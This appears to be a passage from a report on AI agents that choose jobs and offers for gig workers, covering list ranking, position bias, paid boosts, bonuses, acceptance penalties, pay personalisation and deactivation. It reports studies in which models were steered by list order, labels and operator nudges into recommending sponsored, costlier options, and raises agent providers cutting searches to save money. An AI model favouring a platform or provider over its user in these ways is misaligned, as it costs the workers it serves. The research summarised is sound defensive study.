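A good rule for judging offers helps only with the offers an agent sees. Drivers usually get one offer at a time, but job seekers and freelancers search lists that may hold hundreds of jobs, and an agent may stop reading long before the end. Clients also see freelancers in a ranked list. If the list of jobs is badly ordered, an agent can often make up for it by reading further. It has much less influence over where its user ranks in the client's list, and some ways of improving that rank cost the user money.

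### Who gets to the top of a job list

Job sites often let users sort by date or pay, but the default order is usually the site's own relevance ranking. That ranking may depend on how well a job fits the worker's profile, how recently it was posted and how likely the worker is to apply. A platform can also use a worker's acceptance rate when it allocates jobs. Employers can often pay for a better position, for example by sponsoring a listing on Indeed.

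Suppose a site orders jobs by the income it expects from showing each one, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the employer's payment per click. A warehouse job at £16 an hour has a 10% chance of a click, and its employer pays 20p per click, so showing it earns the site 2p on average. A similar job at £13 an hour has a 6% chance, but its employer pays £1 per click, so showing it earns the site 6p on average and the site lists it first, despite the lower wage.

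A ranking can have a large effect when an agent reads only part of the list. Suppose there are 200 suitable listings, 10 of them well paid, and the agent reads the first 50. If the order is random, the agent sees 2.5 of the well-paid jobs on average and misses all 10 only about one time in 20. If the site puts all 10 below position 50, the agent sees none of them, however loyal it is. This can happen without the site intending it, for example if it lists the newest jobs first and the well-paid ones are older than most.

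The agent could avoid the worst case without reading any more listings. If it can open any page of results, it can pick 50 listings at random and see 2.5 well-paid jobs on average, whatever order the site uses. But it would then ignore any useful information in the site's order. As a compromise, the agent could read the first 25 listings and 25 picked at random from the rest. Even if the site had ranked all 10 well-paid jobs last, the agent would find at least one of them about 80% of the time.

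A list's order can also help an agent decide when to stop searching. *The Coin of AI Has Two Sides*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, models a platform whose AI gives each worker the best match available. A worker who gets a poor match can infer that demand is low and stop working, and the platform may lose more from this than it gains from better matching. In some cases the platform does better by telling workers about demand directly. An agent could make a similar inference from a list of 200 jobs. If the best matches come first and the first 20 are poor, the other 180 are unlikely to be better. But if employers can buy the top places, the agent may learn little about the rest from those 20.

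Reading all 200 listings would settle the matter. Suppose each listing costs the agent's provider 0.2p in computing, so reading the 150 listings after the first 50 costs 30p. That is trivial to a worker who finds a job paying £2 an hour more, but a provider that charges a flat subscription has to pay it. With 100,000 users searching once a day, the provider could save about £11 million a year by stopping at 50. A rule on disclosing referral fees wouldn't reveal this conflict of interest, because no platform would have paid the provider anything.

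Platforms can also make wide searches difficult by showing ten results at a time, capping the number of searches, or blocking software that opens pages too quickly. Ride-hailing platforms restrict search the most, since a driver often has to refuse one trip to see the next one.

### Freelancer scores and paid visibility

Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) describes how freelancers responded when a large platform, given the pseudonym TalentFinder, replaced a rating system they understood with a score from an undisclosed algorithm. Some experimented to find out what raised their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform to keep their scores from falling. Their responses depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had already dropped.

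These freelancers were working without AI agents. An agent could experiment more systematically, but it would still struggle to tell which of several changes had changed the score. It would also have to weigh each job's pay against its effect on the score. For example, a client who often leaves harsh reviews might offer $300, but a bad review might cost the freelancer more than that in future work by pushing them down every client's list. The agent could estimate that loss if the platform published its scoring formula, but otherwise an overcautious agent might turn down good work.

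Freelancers can also pay for more prominent placement. On Upwork, they submit proposals using tokens called Connects, which cost 15 cents each in 2025. They can spend extra Connects to boost a proposal towards the top of the client's list, or to boost their profile in clients' search results.

A loyal agent should buy a boost only if

D × G > K

Here D is the increase in the chance of winning the job, G is what the freelancer would gain from the job, and K is the cost of the boost. In the earlier bidding example, a $400 bid had a 35% chance of winning, and the freelancer would gain $200 if it won. A boost that raised that chance to 40% would be worth $10, so the agent should buy it for $4 but not for $12.

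D is hard to estimate. To detect a rise from 35% to 40% reliably, an agent would need the results of roughly 1,500 boosted bids and 1,500 similar unboosted bids, far more than one freelancer is likely to send. An outside agent's provider could collect these results by boosting a random half of its users' bids, with the users' consent. The platform's own records could be misleading because freelancers choose which bids to boost and may pick the ones they already expect to win.

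Competition between accurate agents would also remove much of the benefit. If ten freelancers' agents all work out that the top place is worth $10, they will bid its price up to about $10. The platform keeps that money, the winner gains almost nothing, and the client still hires one person.

Upwork has a conflict of interest because it sells Connects and also supplies Uma, which drafts proposals. There is no evidence that Uma pushes freelancers to buy boosts, but a freelancer who let Uma decide how much to spend on them would be relying on the seller's own tool. With any agent, a freelancer could set a monthly limit and ask for a record of what each boost cost and whether the bid won.

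Boosts may become less valuable as clients use AI agents to read proposals, because an agent can read all of them, while a busy person may look at only the first few. The agent may still favour proposals in certain positions, though, as shopping agents have done with products in experiments.

### How shopping agents respond to order and labels

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a mock online shop to test how AI agents choose products. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a shopper with no particular requirements. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, creating 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product.

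All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The table shows how a single change would affect how often an agent chose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time. The top-row figures are calculated from the study's published estimates.

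| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored, but this effect was smaller than their preference for the top row. A seller who bought a top-row place would therefore still be chosen more often, though only slightly with Gemini. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved up a row could roughly double the price without losing sales. The agents also missed some small savings. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

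Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a ranked list of data instead of a web page. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still had some effect.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated markets. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, negotiated with the businesses' agents by message and paid for an order. The contractor market resembles freelance hiring from the client's side.

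When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, the strongest models chose each about equally often. The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, which did so least often, accepted the third contractor's proposal only 13.3% of the time. If clients' agents behave this way on real platforms, a freelancer may gain more from an agent that replies within seconds than from a boost or a better proposal.

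Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the number of results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. An agent that reads all 200 job listings could therefore make a worse choice than one that reads 50, unless it has a good way to compare them.

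### Newer models and more reasoning

The 2026 experiments suggest that an agent's settings and instructions can greatly reduce the effect of order. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five AI models with human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people, and a low rank did less to stop them inspecting a listing. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly when they used little reasoning. Because reasoning costs money, a provider that charges a flat subscription has a reason to limit it, which would make the agent easier for platforms to steer.

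Specific instructions can matter even more. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash on customer-service tasks that required looking up orders or flight reservations. Without a plan, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the first order in the list 96.7% of the time on the retail tasks. When the list was reversed, it never opened that same order first. Across all three models and both kinds of task, reversing the list reduced how often agents started with the record originally at the top by 63 to 98 percentage points. But when a plan told the agents which record to open first, they almost always followed it, whatever the order of the list.

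The agents could usefully read the records in either order, so opening the top one first wasn't a mistake. Based on this result, a job seeker could tell an agent to open the best-paid listings first. That may work better than telling it to ignore a listing's position, which had little effect on the 2025 shopping agents, but it requires the list to show pay.

Missing information may make an agent easier to steer. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI models choose between software tools and found that order mattered most when the descriptions gave no reason to prefer one tool over another. With two neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in only 21%. A job platform that left pay out of its listings could therefore influence agents more by ordering those listings. Putting the same job first wouldn't steer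 every agent, but a platform that knew which model an agent used could adjust the order for that model.

A job's description can also sway an agent. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI models two closely matched products, added a claim to one and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price. A recommendation from relevant experts offset 19.8%, while "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%. If pay worked the same way, a client's claim to have thousands of satisfied freelancers might make a job paying £14 an hour look as good as one paying £15.80.

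Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much being listed first was worth in terms of price. It was worth at most 3.2% with models that responded strongly to price, 14% with GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% with two models that barely responded to price. A worker's agent should therefore give pay a lot of weight, because pay matters to the worker and because that weight limits the influence of everything else. Most of these models are older than those in *The Default Trap*, so the exact percentages may not apply to agents that workers use now.

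### From shopping to job search

No published experiment appears to have shuffled job listings or their labels and measured which jobs an AI agent chose. The web-agent test *WebRetriever* (2026) includes tasks such as finding a data science position around Boston, but an agent could complete that task without checking whether a better-paid position appeared further down the list. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents play job seekers and companies, but they meet in random pairs and follow set preferences, so there is no ranked list of jobs.

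The shopping results probably apply best to freelancers who pay for each bid, because they have to choose between jobs as a shopper chooses between products. Order matters less to a job seeker who can apply for free. If the agent applies to every suitable job among the 50 it reads, the ranking matters only because it determines which jobs are in that 50.

Drivers face something closer to the first-proposal problem. A filter such as Mystro accepts the first offer above the driver's minimum, even if a better one would have arrived ten seconds later. Unlike an AI model, though, the filter can't be influenced by a flattering description.

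Job seekers also compete with one another, which shoppers usually don't. A job at the top of the list may attract 100 applicants, while an equally good one on page eight attracts ten. A loyal agent might therefore serve its user better by searching where other people and their agents don't. This would matter more if many workers used the same model, because thousands of agents with the same preferences might apply for the same few jobs and leave others without applicants. In the mock shop, some products attracted no purchases, and Claude chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models.

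### Getting past the platform's order

Platforms could give agents every open job as structured data, with separate fields for pay, expected hours, location and posting date. Ordinary code could instantly sort 200 jobs by hourly pay, and an AI model would then only need to read the 20 highest-paying. Sorting by code matters because the agents that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured items in certain places in a list, even when the list was structured. An agent that already has access to the platform could build a similar table itself, but it would have to open every listing and couldn't fill in pay that employers had left out.

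An agent can also judge each description separately. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a model decides whether each possible answer is correct without seeing the others, so their order can't affect its decision. The tests included small open models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, on questions such as what a bank customer wants. For a job search, the agent would need to score each job rather than answer yes or no, because several jobs may be suitable.

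Another approach is to show a model the same list several times in different random orders and combine the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI that ranks job candidates, describes earlier research in which this approach reduced position bias without changing the model. Clients' agents could use it too, which would make boosted proposals less valuable. But comparing a list in four orders takes about four times as much computation, and shuffling can't add a job that the platform never showed.

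An agent that searches several platforms can find more jobs. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of chatbots that recommend sponsored products, suggests price-comparison services as one remedy. A similar service for jobs could help workers, but only if employers couldn't buy higher rankings there too.

Earlier research cited in *Just Ask for a Table* found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the chatbot's operator gently nudged them. The study tested four short requests that users could add to their prompts to counter this kind of steering. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A worker who suspected that an agent's provider was favouring certain employers could ask for a table of every suitable job and its pay. This wouldn't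 help if the provider had already removed the best jobs from the agent's search results.

Labelling paid placements would probably help less than one might expect. In the mock shop, the "Sponsored" label did too little to offset the advantage of a good position. Labels could also harm a worker whose agent automatically marked down sponsored jobs, since an employer may pay for a listing because it needs staff quickly and is willing to pay them well.

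A more useful rule would require a job site to tell agents where each listing would have appeared without payment. An agent could then restore that order before deciding which 50 listings to read, and judge the sponsored jobs by their pay and conditions like any others. Regulators could use the same data to measure how far paid placement pushes well-paid jobs down the list.

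## How bonuses, acceptance rates and personalised offers change an agent's choices

A ranking affects which jobs an agent finds, but a platform can also change what a job is worth. It can pay a bonus for finishing a set number of jobs, send fewer offers to workers who decline a lot, or pay two drivers differently for the same trip. It can also send messages that make a worker want to keep working. An agent can safely ignore the messages, but the worker would lose money if the agent ignored the bonuses and penalties too.

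### Targets, messages and bonuses

A driver who is ready to go home might get a message saying they are £8 short of £150 for the day. If the platform pays a £20 bonus at £150, a trip that pays £8 is worth £28. If nothing happens at £150, the target has no bearing on whether the next trip is worth taking. A loyal agent has to find out whether reaching £150 earns a bonus before it answers the next offer.

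Such a message doesn't affect a simple offer filter, but it may affect an AI model that reads the whole screen. In the shopping tests by Buecheler and colleagues, a low-stock warning had only a small effect on GPT-4o. A provider could avoid even that small effect by giving the model only the terms of each bonus.

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) argues that a public catalogue of harmful designs should include false urgency and concealed wages. The study interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people with a stake in the industry, some of whom described platforms as manipulating incentives. The interviews recorded what people believed about the apps and didn't measure how the designs changed anyone's work. An agent can disregard false urgency, such as a countdown clock, but it can't read a wage that the platform has hidden.

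Advertised earnings can mislead an agent as well as a person. In 2017 Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had exaggerated drivers' earnings. The FTC said Uber had advertised a median annual income of more than $90,000 for UberX drivers in New York, when the real median was $61,000. An agent that used the advertised figure to value a driver's time would set its minimum acceptable pay almost 50% too high and decline trips worth taking. It should use the driver's own records.

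Bonuses are harder to deal with because they pay real money. *When apps are gamified, workers rarely win* (Ilagan, 2024) describes a day's work by Lara, a food-delivery rider in Metro Manila. She earned 1,372 pesos for 22 deliveries, plus a 20-peso tip and a 200-peso bonus for completing a certain number of trips. The daily minimum wage was 610 pesos, though Lara had to pay for her own petrol and maintenance.

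Spread over 22 deliveries, the 200-peso bonus adds only about 9 pesos to the average of 62 pesos per delivery. But a rider who stops too early gets none of it. Suppose Lara had completed 18 of the 22 deliveries she needed for the bonus, and the last four would probably take two hours. They would earn her about 250 pesos in ordinary pay plus the 200-peso bonus, or 225 pesos an hour instead of 125. The platform would be paying her the most per hour at the end of the day, when she was most tired.

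An agent that maximised income would tell Lara to carry on. According to Ilagan, riders who earn more than the minimum wage complain of working 12 to 15 hours to do it. A loyal agent would need to know how long Lara was willing to work, and it would do better to ask her in the morning than when she was four deliveries short of a bonus.

### When a loyal agent should accept a bad job

Penalties for declining offers can have a larger effect than bonuses. In an invented example, a courier waits an average of 10 minutes for a new offer after finishing a job or declining an offer. Each job takes 30 minutes and is equally likely to net £12 or £5.

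If the courier accepts every offer, each job uses 40 minutes, including the wait, and nets £8.50 on average, or £12.75 an hour. If the courier accepts only the £12 jobs, it takes two offers on average to find one, so each job uses 50 minutes and the courier earns £14.40 an hour. The agent should therefore decline the £5 jobs. At £14.40 an hour, half an hour of the courier's time is worth £7.20.

Now suppose that the platform sends offers less often to couriers who decline, so a selective courier waits 16 minutes for each one. Finding and completing a £12 job then takes 62 minutes, and the courier earns £11.61 an hour. A loyal agent should take everything, including the £5 jobs. The two strategies pay the same when

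12 × 60 / (2G + 30) = 12.75

where G is the number of minutes between offers for a selective courier. The answer is about 13.2 minutes. A platform can therefore wipe out the whole benefit of being selective by delaying each offer by a little over three minutes.

An offer filter set to decline anything below £7 would keep declining the £5 jobs, which would cost the courier £1.14 an hour. It would be following the courier's instruction, but that instruction would no longer suit the platform's rules. The agent that accepted every offer would earn the courier more, though an observer might easily mistake it for one that served the platform. Its provider could address that suspicion by showing how the agent had estimated the delay.

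Platforms may also apply the penalty only below a certain acceptance rate. The agent should then accept just enough £5 jobs to stay above that rate, as the following table shows for the same courier.

| When the platform slows offers to 16 minutes | Best policy for the agent | Courier's hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Decline every £5 job | £14.40 |
| Acceptance rate below 60% | Take one in five of the £5 jobs | £13.93 |
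| Acceptance rate below 80% | Take three in five of the £5 jobs | £13.24 |
| After any refusal | Take everything | £12.75 |

The agent can choose which £5 jobs to take, so it could pick those that end near the courier's home. It can do this only if it knows the acceptance-rate threshold and the courier's current rate. Otherwise, it might accept too many bad jobs to be safe, or decline one too many and leave the courier earning £1.63 an hour less than if their rate had stayed just above 80%.

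The same approach works for status tiers, such as the Elite level in Lyft's points scheme, which gives drivers better scheduled trips. An agent should accept extra jobs to reach a tier only if the better trips are likely to make up for what the driver loses on the extra jobs. A badge that brings no better trips is worth nothing to the agent, although the driver may enjoy it.

A streak bonus rewards a worker for completing several jobs in a row without declining an offer. Suppose the platform pays £6 for every three jobs in a row to the earlier courier, whose offers always arrive 10 minutes apart. A courier who takes every job now earns £15.75 an hour. One who still takes only £12 jobs earns £15.43, which includes the bonus when three of them happen to arrive in a row. An agent can raise earnings to £16.15 an hour by waiting for a £12 job to begin the streak, then accepting every offer until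 it gets the bonus. Declining offers before the streak begins loses no progress towards the bonus.

The difference is small, but few people would work out that strategy while driving. The bonus also leads a loyal agent, which previously declined every £5 job, to accept one whenever a streak is under way. The platform pays at most £2 extra per job for this.

### What happens after a driver declines

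Whether real platforms penalise refusals is disputed. Uber denies penalising its US drivers for refusing rides. But Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that drivers who rejected too many rides got fewer offers or lost access to the platform. He is one former driver in a long dispute with Uber, and the system he describes predates its current pay arrangements in France, so his account doesn't establish what happens now.

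British drivers suspect something similar. One told Binns and colleagues that when offers stop after two refusals, a driver naturally wonders whether the system is ignoring them, so they accept the next job even if it doesn't suit them. Drivers could feel this pressure even if Uber imposed no penalty. Offers sometimes stop by chance, and a driver who has just declined two may think the refusals caused it. An agent with good records could tell the driver that such gaps are normal.

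Two Dutch courts emphasised different features of Uber's system. According to Eurofound, when the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber drivers were employees, it pointed to the disciplining effect of the rating system, which affects how Uber distributes rides. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected employee status for drivers as a group, pointing to their freedom to accept or reject rides (Eurofound, 2026). Neither court had to measure how much longer a driver waits after declining a ride, which is the information an agent most needs.

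Outsiders rarely have the records to measure how these incentives change choices. One exception is David Weil, the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in its suit against Uber and Lyft over whether drivers were employees, which the companies settled in 2024. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (Weil, 2026), he explains that he had access to evidence the state had collected from the companies over several years, while most researchers rely on surveys. He concludes that the flexibility platforms advertise mainly benefits the platforms.

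Weil's access makes his view more credible, but he worked for one side and limits himself to what he said publicly at trial. His argument still matters for agents because a driver's freedom to decline is worth less if refusing one trip makes the next one worse. An agent that assumes refusing a trip never has consequences will overestimate that freedom.

A platform can reward commitment, such as working long hours, separately from how often a worker refuses jobs. In *Driving the Drivers*, Yuan studies how a ride-hailing company's software sets drivers' earnings, including through the trips it assigns. A driver's earnings at 7am depended partly on how many hours the driver worked in the rest of the day. Some Indian workers told Kumar and Narayanan they believed that platforms favoured new joiners and people who worked longer hours when assigning jobs. If long hours bring better offers, an agent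 that picks only the two best-paid hours of the day may earn the worker less in those hours than it predicted from its records.

An agent could test for a penalty itself by accepting every offer in some weeks and being selective in others, choosing the weeks at random, and comparing the gaps between offers. If offers arrive at random, it would need about 200 gaps under each strategy to reliably distinguish an average gap of 10 minutes from one of 13.2 minutes. A single courier would need about 30 eight-hour days to collect them. A provider with 100 couriers could collect as many in a day, but it would have to run the test for longer if the platform calculates acceptance rates over several weeks.

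The same kind of record would help an agent decide whether a driver should go to an area where prices are high. Ben Ali says Uber's app drew drivers towards such areas, and that the higher prices had gone by the time they arrived. Suppose a driver who normally earns £14.40 an hour could drive 10 minutes to an area where the next trip would pay £6 extra. The journey costs £2.40 in time and perhaps 60p in fuel, so it is worth making only if the higher pay is at least 50% likely to last until the driver gets a trip. If the agent's records show that it lasts that long three times out of ten, the agent should tell the driver not to go.

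Those records should cover the driver's pay rather than passengers' fares. Binns and colleagues found that drivers earned less per minute on trips with higher fares, so an area with high fares may be a poor place to wait.

### Do offer filters raise drivers' incomes?

Mystro and GigU advertise gains of up to 30%. The Rideshare Guy says research shows that outside apps can raise income by 10–15%, but doesn't name the research. Users of Driver's Seat reported a 13% gain. All of these figures are for people using apps, not AI agents choosing jobs.

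The lower range is plausible. In the courier example, declining the £5 jobs raised hourly earnings by 13% when refusals were free. A 30% increase is harder to believe as a typical result. The bad jobs would have to net less than £2.80, rather than the £5 in the example, and the courier would have to have accepted all of them before installing the filter. Most drivers already decline some offers by hand, so a filter helps only with the bad jobs they would still have accepted.

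In the British records, drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose after dynamic pricing began had slightly higher acceptance rates than the others. One would expect the opposite if being selective were the key to earning more. These drivers also more often received around 76% of the fare, while the other drivers' shares varied more. Both differences were small, and Binns and colleagues found them by exploring the data, not by testing a prediction.

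Better offers may have made those drivers more willing to accept. Alternatively, Uber may send more or better work to drivers who accept more, as the drivers suspected, or the better-paid drivers may have worked in places with fewer bad trips. The records don't show which explanation is right, or which drivers, if any, used a filter. An agent would have reason to accept more bad trips only if Uber were rewarding acceptance.

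The courier example fits both the filter makers' claims and the British finding. A filter that raises earnings by 13% where refusals carry no penalty would lower them by 9% where each refusal lengthens the gap to 16 minutes. A study that averaged the two kinds of place might find almost no effect, even though the filter changed earnings substantially in both.

A convincing trial would give a filter to a random half of the drivers who wanted one and measure everyone's hourly earnings, after costs and including waiting time. If hourly earnings typically vary by £4 around an average of £16, about 100 drivers in each group would be enough to detect a 10% increase reliably. The results would have to include drivers who stopped using the filter, because those who keep it are likely to be the ones it helped.

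It would also have to allow for the effect on other drivers. In the earlier example of ten drivers sharing 100 trips, the two with filters earned $100 each and the others earned $75. Comparing the two groups would suggest that filters raise earnings by a third, although the two users gained only 25% and the ten drivers together gained nothing. Researchers could instead give filters to many drivers in some cities and none in others, then compare whole cities.

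### How declined offers reveal a worker's minimum

A filter can also lower its user's future pay by being consistent. The courier's time in the earlier example is worth £7.20 per half-hour, so the agent might accept any 30-minute job that nets at least that much. The platform doesn't know this minimum but assumes it is between £5 and £13. It can find the minimum by offering pay in the middle of the remaining range each time.

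| Offer, net of costs | Agent's answer | Range left for the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| £9 | Accepts | £5 to £9 |
| £7 | Declines | £7 to £9 |
| £8 | Accepts | £7 to £8 |
| £7.50 | Accepts | £7 to £7.50 |
| £7.25 | Accepts | £7 to £7.25 |

After five offers, the platform can work out the courier's minimum to within 25p. A person deciding by hand might accept £7 on a quiet night and decline £8 when tired, so the platform would need many more offers to learn as much. The platform could also reach much the same estimate without a deliberate test, by using software trained on thousands of past answers to predict which offers a courier will accept.

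If the platform then paid £7.25 for every job, the agent would accept them all and the courier would earn £10.88 an hour, down from £14.40. The agent might then recalculate its minimum from these lower earnings. It would value half an hour at only £5.44 and accept £5.50, so the platform could cut pay again. Pay would stop falling only when the courier could earn more on another platform or would rather not work. The agent therefore needs separate estimates of what the courier could earn elsewhere and the lowest pay the courier would work for.

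One defence is for the agent to pick a new minimum at random for each offer, between £6.20 and £8.20. It would sometimes decline a job worth taking or accept one that wasn't, but if offers were spread evenly across that range, these mistakes would cost the courier only about 8p per offer. The platform could still estimate the courier's true minimum by averaging the agent's answers to many offers, but this would take longer.

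Working on several platforms hides a courier's circumstances better. When a courier declines £8, the platform can't tell whether the pay was too low or a rival had just offered £11. A shared minimum would also hide individual circumstances, since a courier with savings and one behind on the rent would have the same cut-off. However, antitrust law may prevent contractors from agreeing on a minimum.

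The agent could also test whether the platform was reacting to its choices. In randomly chosen weeks, it could decline everything below £9 and check whether the courier's later offers paid more. If they did, refusing low offers might raise the courier's earnings. If pay stayed the same and offers became rarer, the courier would know that the platform responded to refusals with less work instead of more money. The courier would lose every job between £7.20 and £9 in those weeks, so a provider would do better to spread the test across many users and compensate them.

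These defences would be unnecessary if the law stopped platforms from using a worker's past answers to set that worker's pay. A platform could still use all workers' combined answers to predict how much a trip must pay for somebody to take it. A regulator could check compliance by running test accounts that differed only in the lowest pay they accepted, and seeing whether they began to receive different offers.

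### Evidence that platforms personalise pay

A platform that can estimate the lowest pay a worker will accept doesn't necessarily use that estimate to set pay. The TUC (2026) says many platforms' algorithms set an individual price for each job, which can vary from person to person. Uber denied doing this when WFDD (2023), a US public radio station, reported on Dubal's theory of algorithmic wage discrimination. Uber said it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" or use their personal data to set pay rates, and that acceptance rates didn't affect fares.

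Two drivers can still see different pay for innocent reasons, such as pickup distance or a change in demand. Uber told the station that drivers of electric vehicles got an extra $1 per ride. An agent that compares its user's offers with other people's would have to account for these factors before treating a difference as a possible sign of personalisation.

*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) provides stronger evidence than side-by-side comparisons can. Uber moved drivers to algorithmic pay at different times starting in 2022, so Kala could compare changes in earnings between drivers who had switched and those who hadn't yet. This makes it less likely that a general change in demand explains the results. Algorithmic pay lowered average earnings per trip, made pay more personalised and increased inequality among drivers. It also matched drivers and trips more efficiently.

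Lower earnings per trip don't necessarily mean lower hourly earnings, because better matching may let drivers complete more trips per hour. More personalised pay also doesn't prove that Uber looks for the lowest pay each driver will accept, since the software could be setting different pay for different places, hours or cars. But Kala's finding is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Uber's denial, and it gives an agent reason to treat its user's offers as only a rough guide to what other drivers get.

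### The Amsterdam claim

On 2 September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action in Amsterdam challenging Uber's pay system, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*. The action covers everyone who has completed at least one trip as an Uber driver since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK.

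In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an official extract of the claim, WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 of the GDPR both when it sets pay and when it decides which driver gets a trip. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect people. The organisation also says that Uber had no right to train its algorithms on drivers' personal data, and that Uber's profiling is intrusive enough to amount to permanent surveillance at work.

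Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page inviting drivers to join the case, says Uber used their past data to train an algorithm that allocates work and sets pay to maximise its profits. The extract doesn't claim that Uber profiles drivers to find the lowest fare each will accept. An algorithm trained to maximise profits might learn to offer less to drivers who accept lower pay, without anyone at Uber designing it to. To show that this had happened, the organisation would need evidence such as lower offers for comparable trips to drivers with a record of accepting low pay.

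Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on them.

The organisation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' claimed losses, using trip records that drivers had obtained through data access requests. Oxera's preliminary report found that 66.7% of the UK drivers in its data had lost income, an average of £5,337 a year. In the Netherlands, 48% had lost an average of €7,508. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that hourly pay for the affected drivers fell in real terms by £3.44 in the UK and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

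These averages leave out the drivers who didn't lose. If the other third of the UK drivers had broken even, the average loss across the whole group would be about £3,560, and it would be smaller if some had gained. More than half of the Dutch drivers didn't lose. Some drivers earn less from one year to the next under any pay system, so an average that includes only those who lost would show a loss even if dynamic pay had changed nothing. The court will need to see how Oxera separated losses caused by dynamic pay from these ordinary falls in earnings.

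According to the extract, drivers don't know how their behaviour on the platform affects their later pay and trips. Without that information, an agent can't work out how much declining a £5 job would cost the driver either. A ruling that forced Uber to explain the connection could therefore help agents even if drivers won no compensation.

The organisation also wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and destroy the personal data it has used for its pay and allocation models. Deleting the data would do little by itself for a driver whose agent uses a fixed minimum, because a platform could learn that minimum again from five new offers.

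## What the threat of deactivation does to a worker's agent

Deactivation can cost a worker months of income, while slower offers and lower pay cost a few pounds at a time. Even a small risk of deactivation can therefore change which jobs an agent should accept, and whether the worker should use an agent at all.

### How workers lose their accounts

Many deactivations begin with a customer's complaint. When Uber or Lyft receives a safety report about a driver, it suspends the account while it investigates, according to Capital & Main's *Striking Back*. The driver therefore stops earning before anyone has decided whether the report is true. According to Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers*, Lyft's safety team contacts the passenger and any witnesses, then checks messages and route data. If the driver appeals, another member of the same team reviews the evidence. Uber (2023) said a person reviews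 every safety report before the company bans anyone over it.

Platforms also close accounts over low ratings, failed background checks, vehicle problems and breaches of their terms, which can include using banned software. In 2025, Lyft threatened to close drivers' accounts for using such software.

Fraud and identity checks are especially risky for people who use agents. Avedian, in *Uber's NEW Deactivation Policies*, says platforms increasingly flag drivers for "account sharing" because of facial recognition errors. Gregory Hardin, a Chicago driver, told Walk-Morris that after he bought a new iPhone, Uber flagged his account as logged in on another device and deactivated it two weeks after the purchase. Uber's software could similarly flag a driver whose agent logs in from its provider's server.

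### How often it happens, and how often it is a mistake

The most detailed figures on notice come from a survey of 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers in New York City. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports that 70% of the Uber drivers and 76% of the Lyft drivers had no prior notice. Most were experienced, and about three-quarters of the Uber drivers had ratings of at least 4.8 out of 5. Among those deactivated over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said the company never told them when the incident happened.

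The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, collected the responses. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, analysed them. The alliance was campaigning for a law against unfair deactivation, and drivers with a grievance had the most reason to take part. The survey shows that many drivers lose their accounts without warning, but it can't establish how common this is among deactivated drivers. Lyft called the findings unrepresentative.

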